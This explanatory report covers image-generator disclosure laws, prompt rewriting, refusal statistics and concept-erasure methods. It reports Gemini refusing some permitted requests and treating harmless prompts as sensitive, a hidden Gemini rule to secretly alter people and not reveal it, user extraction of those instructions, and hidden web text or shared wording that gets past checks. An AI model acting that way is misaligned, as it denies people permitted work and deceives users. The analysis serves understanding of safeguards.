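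The other two image-model cards from this period work the same way. The Gemini 3 Pro Image card refers readers directly to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) refers them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The company's index, *Model cards*, also lists an October 2026 card for a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1.

Google describes the data for Gemini 3 Pro and related models in the EU summary. It described the content of the images in one sentence, as static visual information "including photography, diagrams, and illustrations". In the field for the names of large public datasets, Google wrote that its datasets cover "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It used almost the same phrase to describe its text data, the content it crawled and the most important websites. It referred readers back to the model cards for details of individual models.

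The base model, Gemini 3 Flash, takes in images but produces only text, so even a full description of its training data would not fully explain how the image version learned to generate images. Google must have trained that version further on pictures, and probably on captions or editing instructions, but none of the three image cards describes this additional data.

Google disclosed far more about performance. The Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card compares the model with five others in nine categories and includes margins of error. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article about the launch, lists what Google did not disclose: the architecture, parameter count, training data and methods, and the part of the system that renders the picture.

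Google used to identify the architecture of its image models. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, from May 2025, names latent diffusion, which means diffusion on a compressed version of the image. Even then, the card described the training data in only one sentence. OpenAI also named its method that spring but not in its 2026 cards.

### Apple's ADM 3 Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced five new models, which it built in collaboration with Google. One of them, ADM 3 Cloud, creates and edits images on Apple's servers. It powers the Image Playground app, custom emoji and some editing tools in Photos.

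Apple described the architecture of one of its language models, AFM 3 Core Advanced, in detail. The model has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, and Apple explained how a phone loads only the parts it needs. For ADM 3 Cloud, Apple gave no parameter count and did not say what kind of image model it is. The D may stand for diffusion, but Apple did not spell out the name. Apple disclosed that the model handles different image shapes and resolutions, that other Apple models guide it, and that small add-on modules called adapters specialise it for particular editing tasks. All five models started from a shared foundation before Apple specialised them.

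The post includes human ratings for text, image understanding, synthetic voices and dictation, but none for the quality or safety of generated images. Apple wrote that it uses a list of sensitive topics, guardrail models for particular languages and red teaming by native speakers. It also wrote that its latest models "show significant progress", but gave no figure to support this. It promised further evaluations in a technical report later that summer.

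Apple's paragraph on training data also covers all five models together. It adds little to the summary the company published in January to comply with California law.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, now section 3111 of California's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, covering twelve points. Apple published its summary on the day the law took effect and followed the statute's order closely.

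| AB 2013 requires | Apple's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Web pages collected by its crawler Applebot, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, user studies, synthetic data; no owner named |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Models that understand and create language and images need large and diverse data |
| Number of data points, as a range if necessary | "Trillions" |
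| Types of data points | Data with labels such as image captions and audio transcripts, some from the original source, others added by people or software |
| Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Yes, alongside public-domain material |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Yes |
| Whether the data includes personal information | No private user data; filters remove some kinds of personal information from web pages |
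| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Apple may use trends from customers who agree to share analytics |
| Cleaning and other processing | Filters for quality, safety, profanity, spam and duplicates |
| Period of collection | Text since 2018, images since 2020, ongoing |
| Dates of first use | Text in 2018, images in 2020 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes, including synthetic image captions |

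Apple addressed every point, but for all its generative models together. "Trillions" may be a fair total for text, images and audio combined, but readers can't tell from it whether the collection has ten million pictures or ten billion. The law also requires a developer to disclose whether the data includes personal information. Apple described its filters but didn't say whether any personal information remains after filtering.

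The law requires little detail, and other developers have provided even less. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) consists of three short paragraphs. It gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens" and the start of collection as "approximately 2024". Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* groups its sources into broad categories, such as public data and data from third parties and users. Less than two months after publishing its disclosure, Black Forest Labs filled in the EU form for FLUX 3 and disclosed that it had more than a billion images, did no crawling and had generated some training images with its own earlier models. Developers seem to disclose more when asked specific questions than when asked for a summary.

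Microsoft appears to use one document for both laws. Its summary follows the EU form but adds questions that match points in AB 2013, such as when Microsoft first used the data (April 2026), whether collection is continuing (no) and whether any of the data is under copyright (yes).

AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued the state at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law would violate the US Constitution by forcing it to give up trade secrets without compensation and compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

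### The European Union's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. The European Commission consulted on a template for this summary in the summer of 2024 and received more than 430 responses, according to its *General FAQ*. In July 2025 it published the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

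The form has three parts. The first covers the provider, the model and the size of the training data. The second covers each type of data source: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

Outsiders could learn a great deal from the answers to two questions in the second part of the form. In one, developers name the large public datasets they used, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. In the other, they must list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained when the form came out.

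None of the five EU summaries in the tables names a website that supplied training images through crawling. Midjourney gives the most relevant domains as ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Meta refers readers to a page about its crawlers. Google lists the four sectors again. Microsoft comes closest. It describes the top 10% of domains as a mix of image hosts, blogs, social platforms, shops and regional portals, dominated by "a handful of large social platforms", but does not name them. Black Forest Labs did not have to answer because it did no crawling.

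When asked about large datasets, developers named only one, Wikipedia, which Microsoft mentioned. Black Forest Labs answered "N/a", which, taken literally, means that none of its public datasets passed the 3% threshold. That is possible only if it used at least 34 public datasets for images. In another field, it named one public dataset, Egocentric-100K, as an example.

The law allows some vagueness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, point out that the AI Act's preamble calls for summaries that are comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". But developers are asked to list domain names on the form, and ".com" alone does not identify a website.

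The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Compliance was slow at first. Open Future, a European campaign group, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without a meaningful summary. By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries from any developer.

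AI Accountability Lab, to which two of those three researchers belong, had counted 80 summaries by early December 2026. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary but did not seem to have one, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and four versions of FLUX.2. The AI Office is investigating compliance and can impose fines. No official register of the summaries exists, so finding one can mean searching the developer's website.

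### The case for fuller disclosure and the objections to it

The strongest evidence that disclosure is useful comes from LAION-5B and CommonPool, where outsiders found illegal images and identity documents that the builders' own filters had missed. Similar material may have passed the filters at OpenAI or Midjourney, but outsiders cannot check. If these companies listed their sources, researchers could examine the same websites and public datasets and estimate what a given filter would miss, though they still could not search the training data itself.

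Rights holders need different information. A photographer has to know that a developer used her pictures before she can object or seek payment. The Commission designed the summaries partly for people in her position. She mainly needs the names of the websites, and the architecture hardly matters to her. She also needs to know who collected the data. Black Forest Labs obtained its data from third parties and wrote only that they take "a variety of measures" to comply with the law. It did not name them, so a photographer who told crawlers to keep away from her site cannot check whether they obeyed.

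Disclosure also makes it easier to hold companies to their promises. If a company publishes the recall of its training-data filter, outsiders can compare it with the next version's and ask about any drop. OpenAI describes its filtering as "rigorous" in its card, which is too vague to be proved wrong.

Developers object to disclosure mainly because they consider the composition of a dataset a trade secret. Two companies with similar computers and methods may differ mostly in how they choose and caption their images, so the exact details would be valuable to a competitor. The same applies to the details of an architecture. Open Future (2024) accepts that developers cannot share all training data openly but argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about it. Similarly, the EU form has developers describe the measures they took to deal with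 illegal content but lets them leave out trade secrets and details of internal business practices.

Competition is a better reason to withhold training methods than to withhold totals. A competitor would learn little from the number of images, rounded to the nearest billion, and Getty publishes its own number. Apple's secrecy is especially hard to explain this way, since it published the size and inner workings of a language model that it presents as a major innovation. Developers of open-weight models can't keep the architecture or parameter count secret once they release the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can inspect both.

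Microsoft and Midjourney both write that confidentiality terms prevent them from naming some of their suppliers. Confidentiality is a good reason to omit names and prices, but it does not explain why neither company gives the overall share of images it licensed. Midjourney also cites confidential deals where the form asks for the name of its web crawler, which website owners need in order to block it.

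Legal risk probably explains more of the silence than developers admit. The law firm Slaughter and May says developers are becoming more reluctant to disclose their data as rights holders demand to know whether it includes their work. A list of websites could be used as evidence in a copyright case, so a company facing such claims has a strong incentive to disclose only something as vague as ".com". This reason applies almost entirely to the names of datasets and websites. It is also the weakest reason from the public's point of view, because the EU rule is partly meant to help people enforce their rights.

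Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A public list of links can lead people to illegal images, as LAION's did before anyone knew the images were there. Someone who knew which sites a company crawls and its filter's exact threshold could plant harmful pictures that score just below that threshold. Publishing the share of images a filter removes, or how many it misses on a test set, creates neither risk. OpenAI published figures on the share removed for DALL·E 2.

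Several of the missing items could be disclosed without raising any of these objections. OpenAI could answer yes or no on whether it trains on photos that ChatGPT users upload, and the EU form already includes a question about user data in general. A safety result for ADM 3 Cloud would not reveal a supplier, a website or a filter setting, and OpenAI publishes such results for its own image models.

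## How the language model and the image model work together

OpenAI, Google and Apple all use language models to help turn a user's request into a picture. The language model can refuse the request, reword it or add details. How it is connected to the image model determines where it can do this and how much of the conversation the image model receives.

### A language model that writes the prompt

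In October 2023 OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's language model and DALL·E 3 were separate, and only text passed from one to the other. If a user typed "a doctor with a patient", the language model read this along with instructions from OpenAI that the user could not see. If it accepted the request, it wrote a longer description of the room, the lighting and the two people, and sent that to DALL·E 3. The image model did not receive the rest of the conversation.

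Prompt rewriting improved the pictures because OpenAI had trained DALL·E 3 mostly on long, detailed captions. Another model had written 95% of the training captions, according to *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (James Betker and colleagues, 2023). A five-word prompt looked unlike most of these captions, so the researchers recommended having a language model expand it.

OpenAI also used rewriting as a safeguard. According to its system card for DALL·E 3, the language model removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and gave people specific attributes when the user hadn't specified any. A request for a named politician at a lectern might become one for a grey-haired man in a dark suit. DALL·E 3 might have learned the politician's face in training, but the rewritten prompt would not contain the name that would have led it to draw that face.

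Rewriting a prompt is gentler than refusing it, but it can go wrong without the user noticing. OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning. Early versions added too much detail about people and sometimes gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

### Gemini's historical images in February 2024

Google had a much more public failure with the same design. In early February 2024, it added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. The chatbot's language model passed requests to a separate image model, Imagen 2.

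Later that month, users began posting historically inaccurate pictures. When they asked for German soldiers from 1943, Gemini produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Requests for popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups. On 22 February, Google paused all image generation of people.

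Some users got Gemini to print what appeared to be its hidden instructions. These told it to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever a user asked for people without specifying them, and not to reveal the instructions. Such a rule would produce images like the soldiers if it applied to every request with people in it. Gemini would change "a German soldier in 1943" to "an Asian woman as a German soldier in 1943", and Imagen 2 would draw that.

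The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show that range but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had started to treat harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan did not quote any hidden instructions, and "tuning" could mean instructions, further training or both.

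Google was trying to solve a real problem. When OpenAI later tested DALL·E 3 with prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", 90% of the people it drew appeared white. Google's mistake was to apply one correction to every prompt. Testing prompts with only one historically plausible answer would probably have exposed the mistake before launch.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff and promised stricter launch procedures and more testing. In August 2024, Google let paying users generate images of people again, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Google still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. It has since moved image generation into the Gemini models themselves. In the February 2026 model card for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind lists "historically accurate scenes" among the things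 the model can produce, but gives no score for historical accuracy or wrongful refusals.

In 2025, OpenAI published a score for how often the people in a picture had the attributes expected from prompts such as "the founding fathers". DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the new GPT-4o generator 97%. The new generator also drew a wider range of people when the prompt didn't specify their attributes, with the share who appeared white falling from 90% to 67%. So a model can become both more accurate and more varied, at least on OpenAI's own tests.

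### One model for language and images

GPT-4o uses native image generation, in which a model that handles language also produces the picture. It replaced DALL·E as ChatGPT's standard image generator in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*. OpenAI says this design lets the model link what it learned from text with what it learned from images.

If a user uploads a photo of a living room, discusses colours with ChatGPT and then types "show me the second option", a native model can use the photo and the earlier messages directly. With DALL·E 3, the language model would have had to describe the room in words. Google's Nano Banana 2 accepts up to a million tokens of text and images, enough for a very long conversation, and can answer with text, a picture or both.

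The extra context may reveal that a harmless-looking request is the last step in an attempt to humiliate a classmate. But it also lets a user build up a forbidden picture over several turns, none of which looks bad alone. A native model also does not need a written description that another program could inspect or edit, so the developer loses a convenient place to intervene.

OpenAI's native system kept a boundary between the chat model and the image tool. According to the 2025 addendum, the chat model could refuse to start image generation. If it called the image tool, separate classifiers could then block the prompt. Further checks examined the finished picture.

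OpenAI measured what the chat model's refusals added to the separate checks by running prompts from its human red teamers through the system twice, first with only the checks and then with the refusals as well. It did the same with prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test prompts | Chat model can refuse | Forbidden image got through | Permitted request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human red teamers | No | 4.5% | 5.9% |
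| From human red teamers | Yes | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Reflecting real use | No | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Reflecting real use | Yes | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the refusals prevented about a third of the failures but more than doubled the number of wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals were most common for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where the system refused about one permitted request in five. On the prompts meant to reflect real use, the refusals made almost no difference. The failure rate on these prompts was higher than on the red teamers' prompts, which is surprising, and OpenAI does not explain it.

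Some refusals enforce company policies that have little to do with danger, such as the one OpenAI added for requests to imitate the style of a living artist. A language model suits this kind of rule because the violation is in the request. A check of only the finished picture would have to recognise the style and know whether the artist was alive.

Google has not published a comparable breakdown. Its card for Nano Banana 2 lists safeguards in training and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", but does not describe where in the process the filters act.

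The term "native" has become harder to apply to OpenAI's newer products. The card for Images 2.5 gives the two image models their own names, Sunburst and Flare, and describes checks that run before a request reaches them. OpenAI does not disclose how closely the image models are connected to ChatGPT's language model.

### Safe completion

ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request and can use tools before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to respond to a harmful request by making a harmless picture, a method it calls safe completion. In the standard mode, the system either draws what the user asked for or blocks the request.

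OpenAI first described the method for text. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), its researchers explain that older training taught a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then comply or refuse. Safe completion judges the answer instead. During training, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

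r = h × s

Suppose someone asks for a photorealistic image of a severed limb for a first-aid poster. In this invented example, a gory picture scores h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A clean diagram of how to apply a tourniquet scores h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. Over many such examples, the model learns to look for the most useful answer that is still safe. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used this exact formula for images.

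The method seems to leave fewer rule-breaking images for later checks to catch. In OpenAI's adversarial test, 6.7% of the images generated in thinking mode broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22% in standard mode. The method also avoids a problem with refusals, from which a determined user can learn exactly which wording to change.

But a user may not realise that the system has changed the request. Someone who asks for a severed limb will easily notice the change, but a historian who asks for a realistic picture of a massacre might get a sanitised one and take it for the model's best attempt. Safe completion also makes testing harder. Researchers who count refusals will miss these cases, and those who count harmless pictures can't easily tell whether the system changed the request deliberately or the model drew it badly. OpenAI does not report how often thinking mode tells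 users about a change.

### Apple's guided image model

Apple's ADM 3 Cloud follows a third design, in which other Apple models guide a separate image model. Apple does not explain how this guidance works. The language models might rewrite the prompt, convert it into the numbers that steer the image model, or both.

More is known about what goes in. Image Playground can open inside other companies' apps, and Apple's *Create high-quality images using Image Playground*, a video for developers, shows how this works in a greeting-card app:

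1. The app passes Image Playground a short theme, such as "cherry blossoms", and the text of the card. For a long text, Apple's software picks out the most relevant ideas.
2. The app or the user can add a photo or a rough drawing as a visual suggestion. The user can also choose a person from their photo library.
3. The user edits the description, and ADM 3 Cloud makes the picture on Apple's servers.
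4. The user previews the result, and the app receives the file only if the user accepts it.

Extraction is a mild form of rewriting. If a birthday message mentions a cake and a recent operation, the software might pass only the cake to the image model. Apple presents extraction as a way to get a relevant picture and does not describe it as a safeguard.

One of the model's adapters, its small add-on modules, serves Spatial Reframing, an editing feature in Photos. Others handle changes that users make by touch, and pictures of specific people in Image Playground. Apple does not specify which kind of adapter it uses. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, engineers leave a large table of the model's numbers W unchanged and add the product of two thin tables:

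W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The company can store one large model and switch adapters for each feature.

This arrangement lets a company train each feature for a narrow purpose. An adapter for reframing a photo, for instance, does not need to respond to a request to change someone's clothes. But each adapter produces a slightly different model, so testing the base model does not cover them all. Creţu and colleagues' experiment with the Pokémon character showed that a little further training can teach a model to draw something it could not draw before. Apple does not explain where its guardrail models act when someone makes a picture.

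Apple says it never stores the data behind these requests and cannot access it. OpenAI uses both software and people to review conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some accounts. Apple's privacy promises rule out this kind of review, so it has to rely more on checks at the time of the request.

### Search, memory and saved photos

Several newer features give the generator information that was in neither the prompt nor the training data.

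Images 2.0 can search the web in thinking mode. Without searching, it cannot accurately draw people or events from after December 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. Google's Nano Banana 2 retrieves pictures as well as text. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, gives an example prompt that tells the model to find visual references for a museum before drawing it.

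Search weakens the protection that training-data filters provide. A developer may have removed most photos of a private person from the training data, but a search could find one in yesterday's local news. Web pages can also contain hidden text written to manipulate any model that reads them. In Google DeepMind's tests, search and thinking together raised the score for accurate infographics from 1,074 to 1,114. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means people would prefer the version with search and thinking about 56% of the time. The card contains no equivalent figure for safety.

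With the user's permission, Gemini can also draw on their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data to personalize images, so a short prompt such as "design my dream house" is enough. *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app* (Sivaramakrishnan and Sharon, 2026) announced this feature in April for paying subscribers in the United States. Google extended it to all eligible US users for free at the end of June (Sharon, 2026).

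For pictures of people, Gemini uses the names that users have given to faces in Google Photos, according to Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana may be about to feel* (2026). Someone can ask for a clay-animation picture of their family without uploading anything. The feature is off by default, a Sources button shows which photo Gemini chose, and Google says it does not directly train its models on the photo library. These protections are for the account holder, and the relatives, friends and former partners in the library have no say. Gemini could also put something from an email, such as an illness, into a picture that the user then shares.

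Growcoot (2026), in *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model*, explains that ChatGPT treats an uploaded photo much like a prompt and makes a new picture. Many people think it retouches the original, and a police department in Maine made this mistake in 2025. When Growcoot tried Images 2.5 on photos of a colleague, the first result looked little like him. The second was unnervingly close, although his fingers seemed to be inside the camera he was holding.

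Developers are working to make edits more faithful. Google's newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, is less likely to make changes the user didn't ask for, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. Better likenesses make the product more useful for family pictures but also make fake pictures of real people more convincing.

With Images 2.6, users can save a photo under a name and reuse it in later conversations. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* describes saving a picture of a cat called Chester, then typing "Make a GIF of @Chester on the moon". If the photo shows a person, a check that reads only the new prompt processes only a short name in place of the photo. It needs the saved photo to detect that the request involves a real person, perhaps a child.

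Images 2.5 had already added sketches, templates and prompts that users can share. The Next Web described these additions as interface work. Sharing also matters for safety, because if one user finds wording that gets past the checks, others could apply it to their own photos.

The developers' documents assess few of these features separately.

| Feature | Document | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
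| Web search in ChatGPT | Images 2.0 card | Safety results for thinking mode as a whole, none for search |
| Web search in Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 model card | Quality scores for search and thinking combined, no safety figures |
| Editing uploads in ChatGPT | 2025 addendum | Tests with and without uploads, combined into one result; a separate test of the classifier that detects children |
| Editing uploads in ChatGPT | Images 2.5 card | A joint check of photo and prompt, with no separate result for edits |
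| Editing uploads in Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 model card | Quality scores, no safety figures |
| Sketches, templates and shared prompts | Images 2.5 card | Named as new features, no separate results |
| Personal photos in Gemini | February 2026 model card | Not mentioned; Google launched the feature two months later |
| People from the photo library, touch edits and reframing | Apple's June 2026 post | No safety results for images |

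OpenAI introduced saved reference photos after publishing the Images 2.5 card. It summarises the Images 2.6 card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the marking of images, without mentioning saved photos.

### What users can learn about hidden instructions

In these documents, none of the three companies publishes the instructions its language model receives. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card mentions "safety prompts" designed to block certain requests but does not give their wording. Google's card for Nano Banana 2 and Apple's post mention neither hidden instructions nor prompt rewriting.

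Rewritten prompts used to be easier to find. When ChatGPT used DALL·E 3, a user could open a finished picture and read the rewritten prompt used to make it. OpenAI's developer interface also returned the revised text, and its documentation describes a similar field for the newer image tool. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how often, or in what ways, rewriting changes the meaning of a request.

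Companies have a reason to keep safety instructions private, since someone who knows the exact rule can word a prompt to get around it. That reason is much weaker for hiding the rewritten version of a user's prompt, because showing it would reveal only one result of the rules and would let the user spot a mistake. In February 2024, a Gemini user who could see the words "an Asian woman" in the rewritten prompt would have understood why the soldier looked wrong. With a native model, though, there may be no rewritten prompt to show.

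### Why the developer interface may behave differently

Researchers often test image generators through the developer interface, or API, because it lets a program send thousands of prompts and save every result. The system they test this way may differ from the one in the consumer app.

OpenAI lets developers use its image model in two ways. In one, a language model receives the request, rewrites it and calls the image tool, much as in ChatGPT. In the other, the developer's software sends a prompt straight to the image model, without the conversation or ChatGPT's own instructions. The table of results for GPT-4o's generator gives an idea of the possible effect. On the red teamers' prompts, removing the chat model's refusals raised the failure rate by more than half and cut wrongful refusals from 14.4% to 5.9%.

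Developers can also relax OpenAI's moderation setting, which is "auto" by default. *Why GPT Image 2 Production Safety Matters More Than Speed*, an article for developers, advises keeping the default rather than relaxing it to reduce false alarms. A tester who relaxes the setting will probably get more forbidden images than a ChatGPT user would.

The ChatGPT app has features that can change results in either direction. It may have the user's age on record, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to people it believes are under 18. It may also have saved photos and memories that an API test lacks. Release dates can differ too. ChatGPT got GPT-4o's generator some weeks before developers did, while Google put Nano Banana 2 into the Gemini app, Search, its advertising service and several developer tools on the same day. Some of Google's safeguards are part of the product rather than the model, so a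 result from one of these products may not hold for the others.

OpenAI limits the results in its Images 2.5 card to the model and safeguard configurations it evaluated. Outside testers can show what their own results apply to by recording the product, the date, the account type and every setting they changed.

Apple has nearly eliminated the difference between what developers and customers use, which creates another difficulty for researchers. It has deprecated ImageCreator, an interface that let apps generate pictures directly from code, and advises developers to use the same Image Playground screen as customers instead. Results from that screen should reflect the real product well, but someone has to approve each picture by hand, and Apple limits how many a user can make. Testers also have to check which model they are using, because the screen can offer ChatGPT as an alternative to Apple's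 own.

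## Safeguards inside the image model

When a developer's software sends a prompt straight to an image model, no language model can refuse or soften it first. The result depends on the image model's training data and on any safety measures its developer added later. Some of these measures steer the model away from unwanted content each time it makes a picture, while others change its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

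### Steering away from a concept

Safety guidance extends classifier-free guidance, the method that strengthens a prompt's effect by exaggerating the difference it makes. DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all use classifier-free guidance, according to *Generative Models* (2026). During training, the developer hides some of the captions so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without text. To make a picture, the software combines the two estimates:

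ε̃ = ε(z_t) + s · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t)]

Here z_t is the noisy picture at step t, p is the prompt and s is the guidance scale. Suppose the estimate for one of the numbers that make up the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 7, the combined estimate is 0.2 + 7 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 2.3.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third estimate based on a text u that describes unwanted content. Their text was a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The formula becomes

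ε̄ = ε(z_t) + s · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z_t, u) − ε(z_t)]

The factor μ is meant to apply the correction only where the prompt pulls the picture towards the unwanted content, and it is zero elsewhere. If the third estimate in the example is 0.6 and μ is 1, then γ is 0.4 and the combined estimate falls from 2.3 to −0.5, which pushes that part of the picture in the opposite direction. The software can also wait a few steps before applying the correction, so that the composition is set first and the correction changes only details.

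Safety guidance can help when a harmless prompt produces an unwanted picture. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries. More than 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all the countries. A prompt check would be unlikely to flag those two words. But guidance takes more computing because it needs an extra estimate at every step, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the safety term out.

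### Removing a concept from the weights

Concept removal trains a finished model a little further so that it stops drawing something. Since this changes the weights, there is no separate safety term to leave out. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, developed a widely used method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will change. For a concept c, such as nudity, the frozen copy supplies the target

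ε_target = ε_frozen(x_t, t) − η · [ε_frozen(x_t, c, t) − ε_frozen(x_t, t)]

and training minimises the squared difference

‖ε_new(x_t, c, t) − ε_target‖²

The bracketed term is how much the concept's name changes the frozen model's estimate. The target subtracts this change instead of adding it, and η scales the amount subtracted. With the earlier estimates of 0.2 and 0.5 and η at 1, the target is −0.1. The new copy therefore learns to respond to the word "nudity" as if the user had asked for a picture without any. The method needs no new images because the frozen model can already depict the concept.

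The results depend on which weights the developer changes. Changing only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture removes Van Gogh's style when a user names him and mostly doesn't affect other artists' styles. Changing the other layers affects Van Gogh's style everywhere, including in pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend changing these other layers to remove nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it.

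Concept removal takes far less computation than filtering the training data and retraining from scratch. ESD, a concept-removal method, takes 1,000 small training updates, while Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered data, took 150,000 hours of processor time. Among images generated from I2P, a standard set of 4,703 prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and still found them in 417 from version 2.0.

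People can often recover a concept that has been removed from an image model, although Gandikota and colleagues wrote that even a user with access to the weights could not get around the removal.

Most of this research concerns diffusion models, but OpenAI's 2025 generator was autoregressive. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to autoregressive models. A frozen copy of the model generates the unwanted picture one token at a time. At each token, the software compares the frozen copy's predictions with and without the prompt, then trains the new copy to favour tokens that lead away from the concept.

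The researchers tested three models on four sets of prompts that tend to produce nudity. For one model, Liquid, the share of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 45.8% to 3.7% on a set that people had checked, and from 91.6% to 3.2% on an adversarial set. Image quality fell slightly. Liquid's FID, a score for how far a model's images differ statistically from a reference collection (lower is better), rose from 14.2 to 15.4.

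Gore was much harder to remove. Its detection rate fell from 87.7% to 39.1% on Liquid, but only from 94.7% to 77.8% on Janus-Pro. Stronger removal can also damage ordinary pictures. On Emu3-Gen, the third model, doubling η cut nudity on the adversarial set from 11.6% to 5.3% but raised FID from 15.3 to 25.6.

The need to suppress many things at once may be the bigger obstacle for a consumer product. When Shakibania and colleagues removed one or two kinds of object from Janus-Pro, the detector no longer found them, but with five kinds removed, it still found them in 48% of images on average. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to defeat their method.

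### Preference tuning

Preference tuning teaches a model from pairs of pictures made for the same prompt. For "a woman on a beach", one picture might show her in a swimsuit and the other naked. A person or a classifier marks the first as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce pictures like it. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ( β · [ log (p_new(x⁺ | c) / p_old(x⁺ | c)) − log (p_new(x⁻ | c) / p_old(x⁻ | c)) ] )

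where x⁺ is the preferred picture, x⁻ the rejected one and c the prompt. Each fraction compares how likely the picture is under the new model and under the old one. The loss shrinks as the new model favours x⁺ over x⁻ more than the old model did. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the old one. These probabilities are hard to calculate for diffusion models, so developers compare errors in the noise estimates instead.

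Developers already use preference tuning to make pictures more attractive, so they can add safety examples to the same process. Unlike ESD, preference tuning doesn't need a name for the unwanted concept, but it needs enough pairs of preferred and rejected pictures to cover the situations that matter. If most of the rejected pictures show bare skin, the model may also get worse at drawing swimmers or medical diagrams. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) combines the two approaches by training the model to maximise a reward for concept removal.

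### SafePatch and other add-ons

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a separate module to correct them. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, built one called SafePatch. It starts as a copy of part of the image model and adds its own correction S to the noise estimate at each step:

ε̃ = ε(z_t, t, p) + S(z_t, t, p, i)

The instruction i describes a repair, such as "Add clothes to the person". To train the module, the researchers paired unsafe prompts with safe pictures that kept everything else in the request. They also included ordinary captioned photos to teach the module to do nothing when a request is harmless.

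Meng and colleagues compared SafePatch with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the I2P prompts to measure safety and everyday captions to measure quality. The CLIP score in the table measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Method | Unsafe images on I2P | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 27% | 25.2 | 31.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 12% | 26.7 to 36.5, depending on strength | 29.1 to 31.2 |
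| ESD | 20% | 24.6 | 30.4 |
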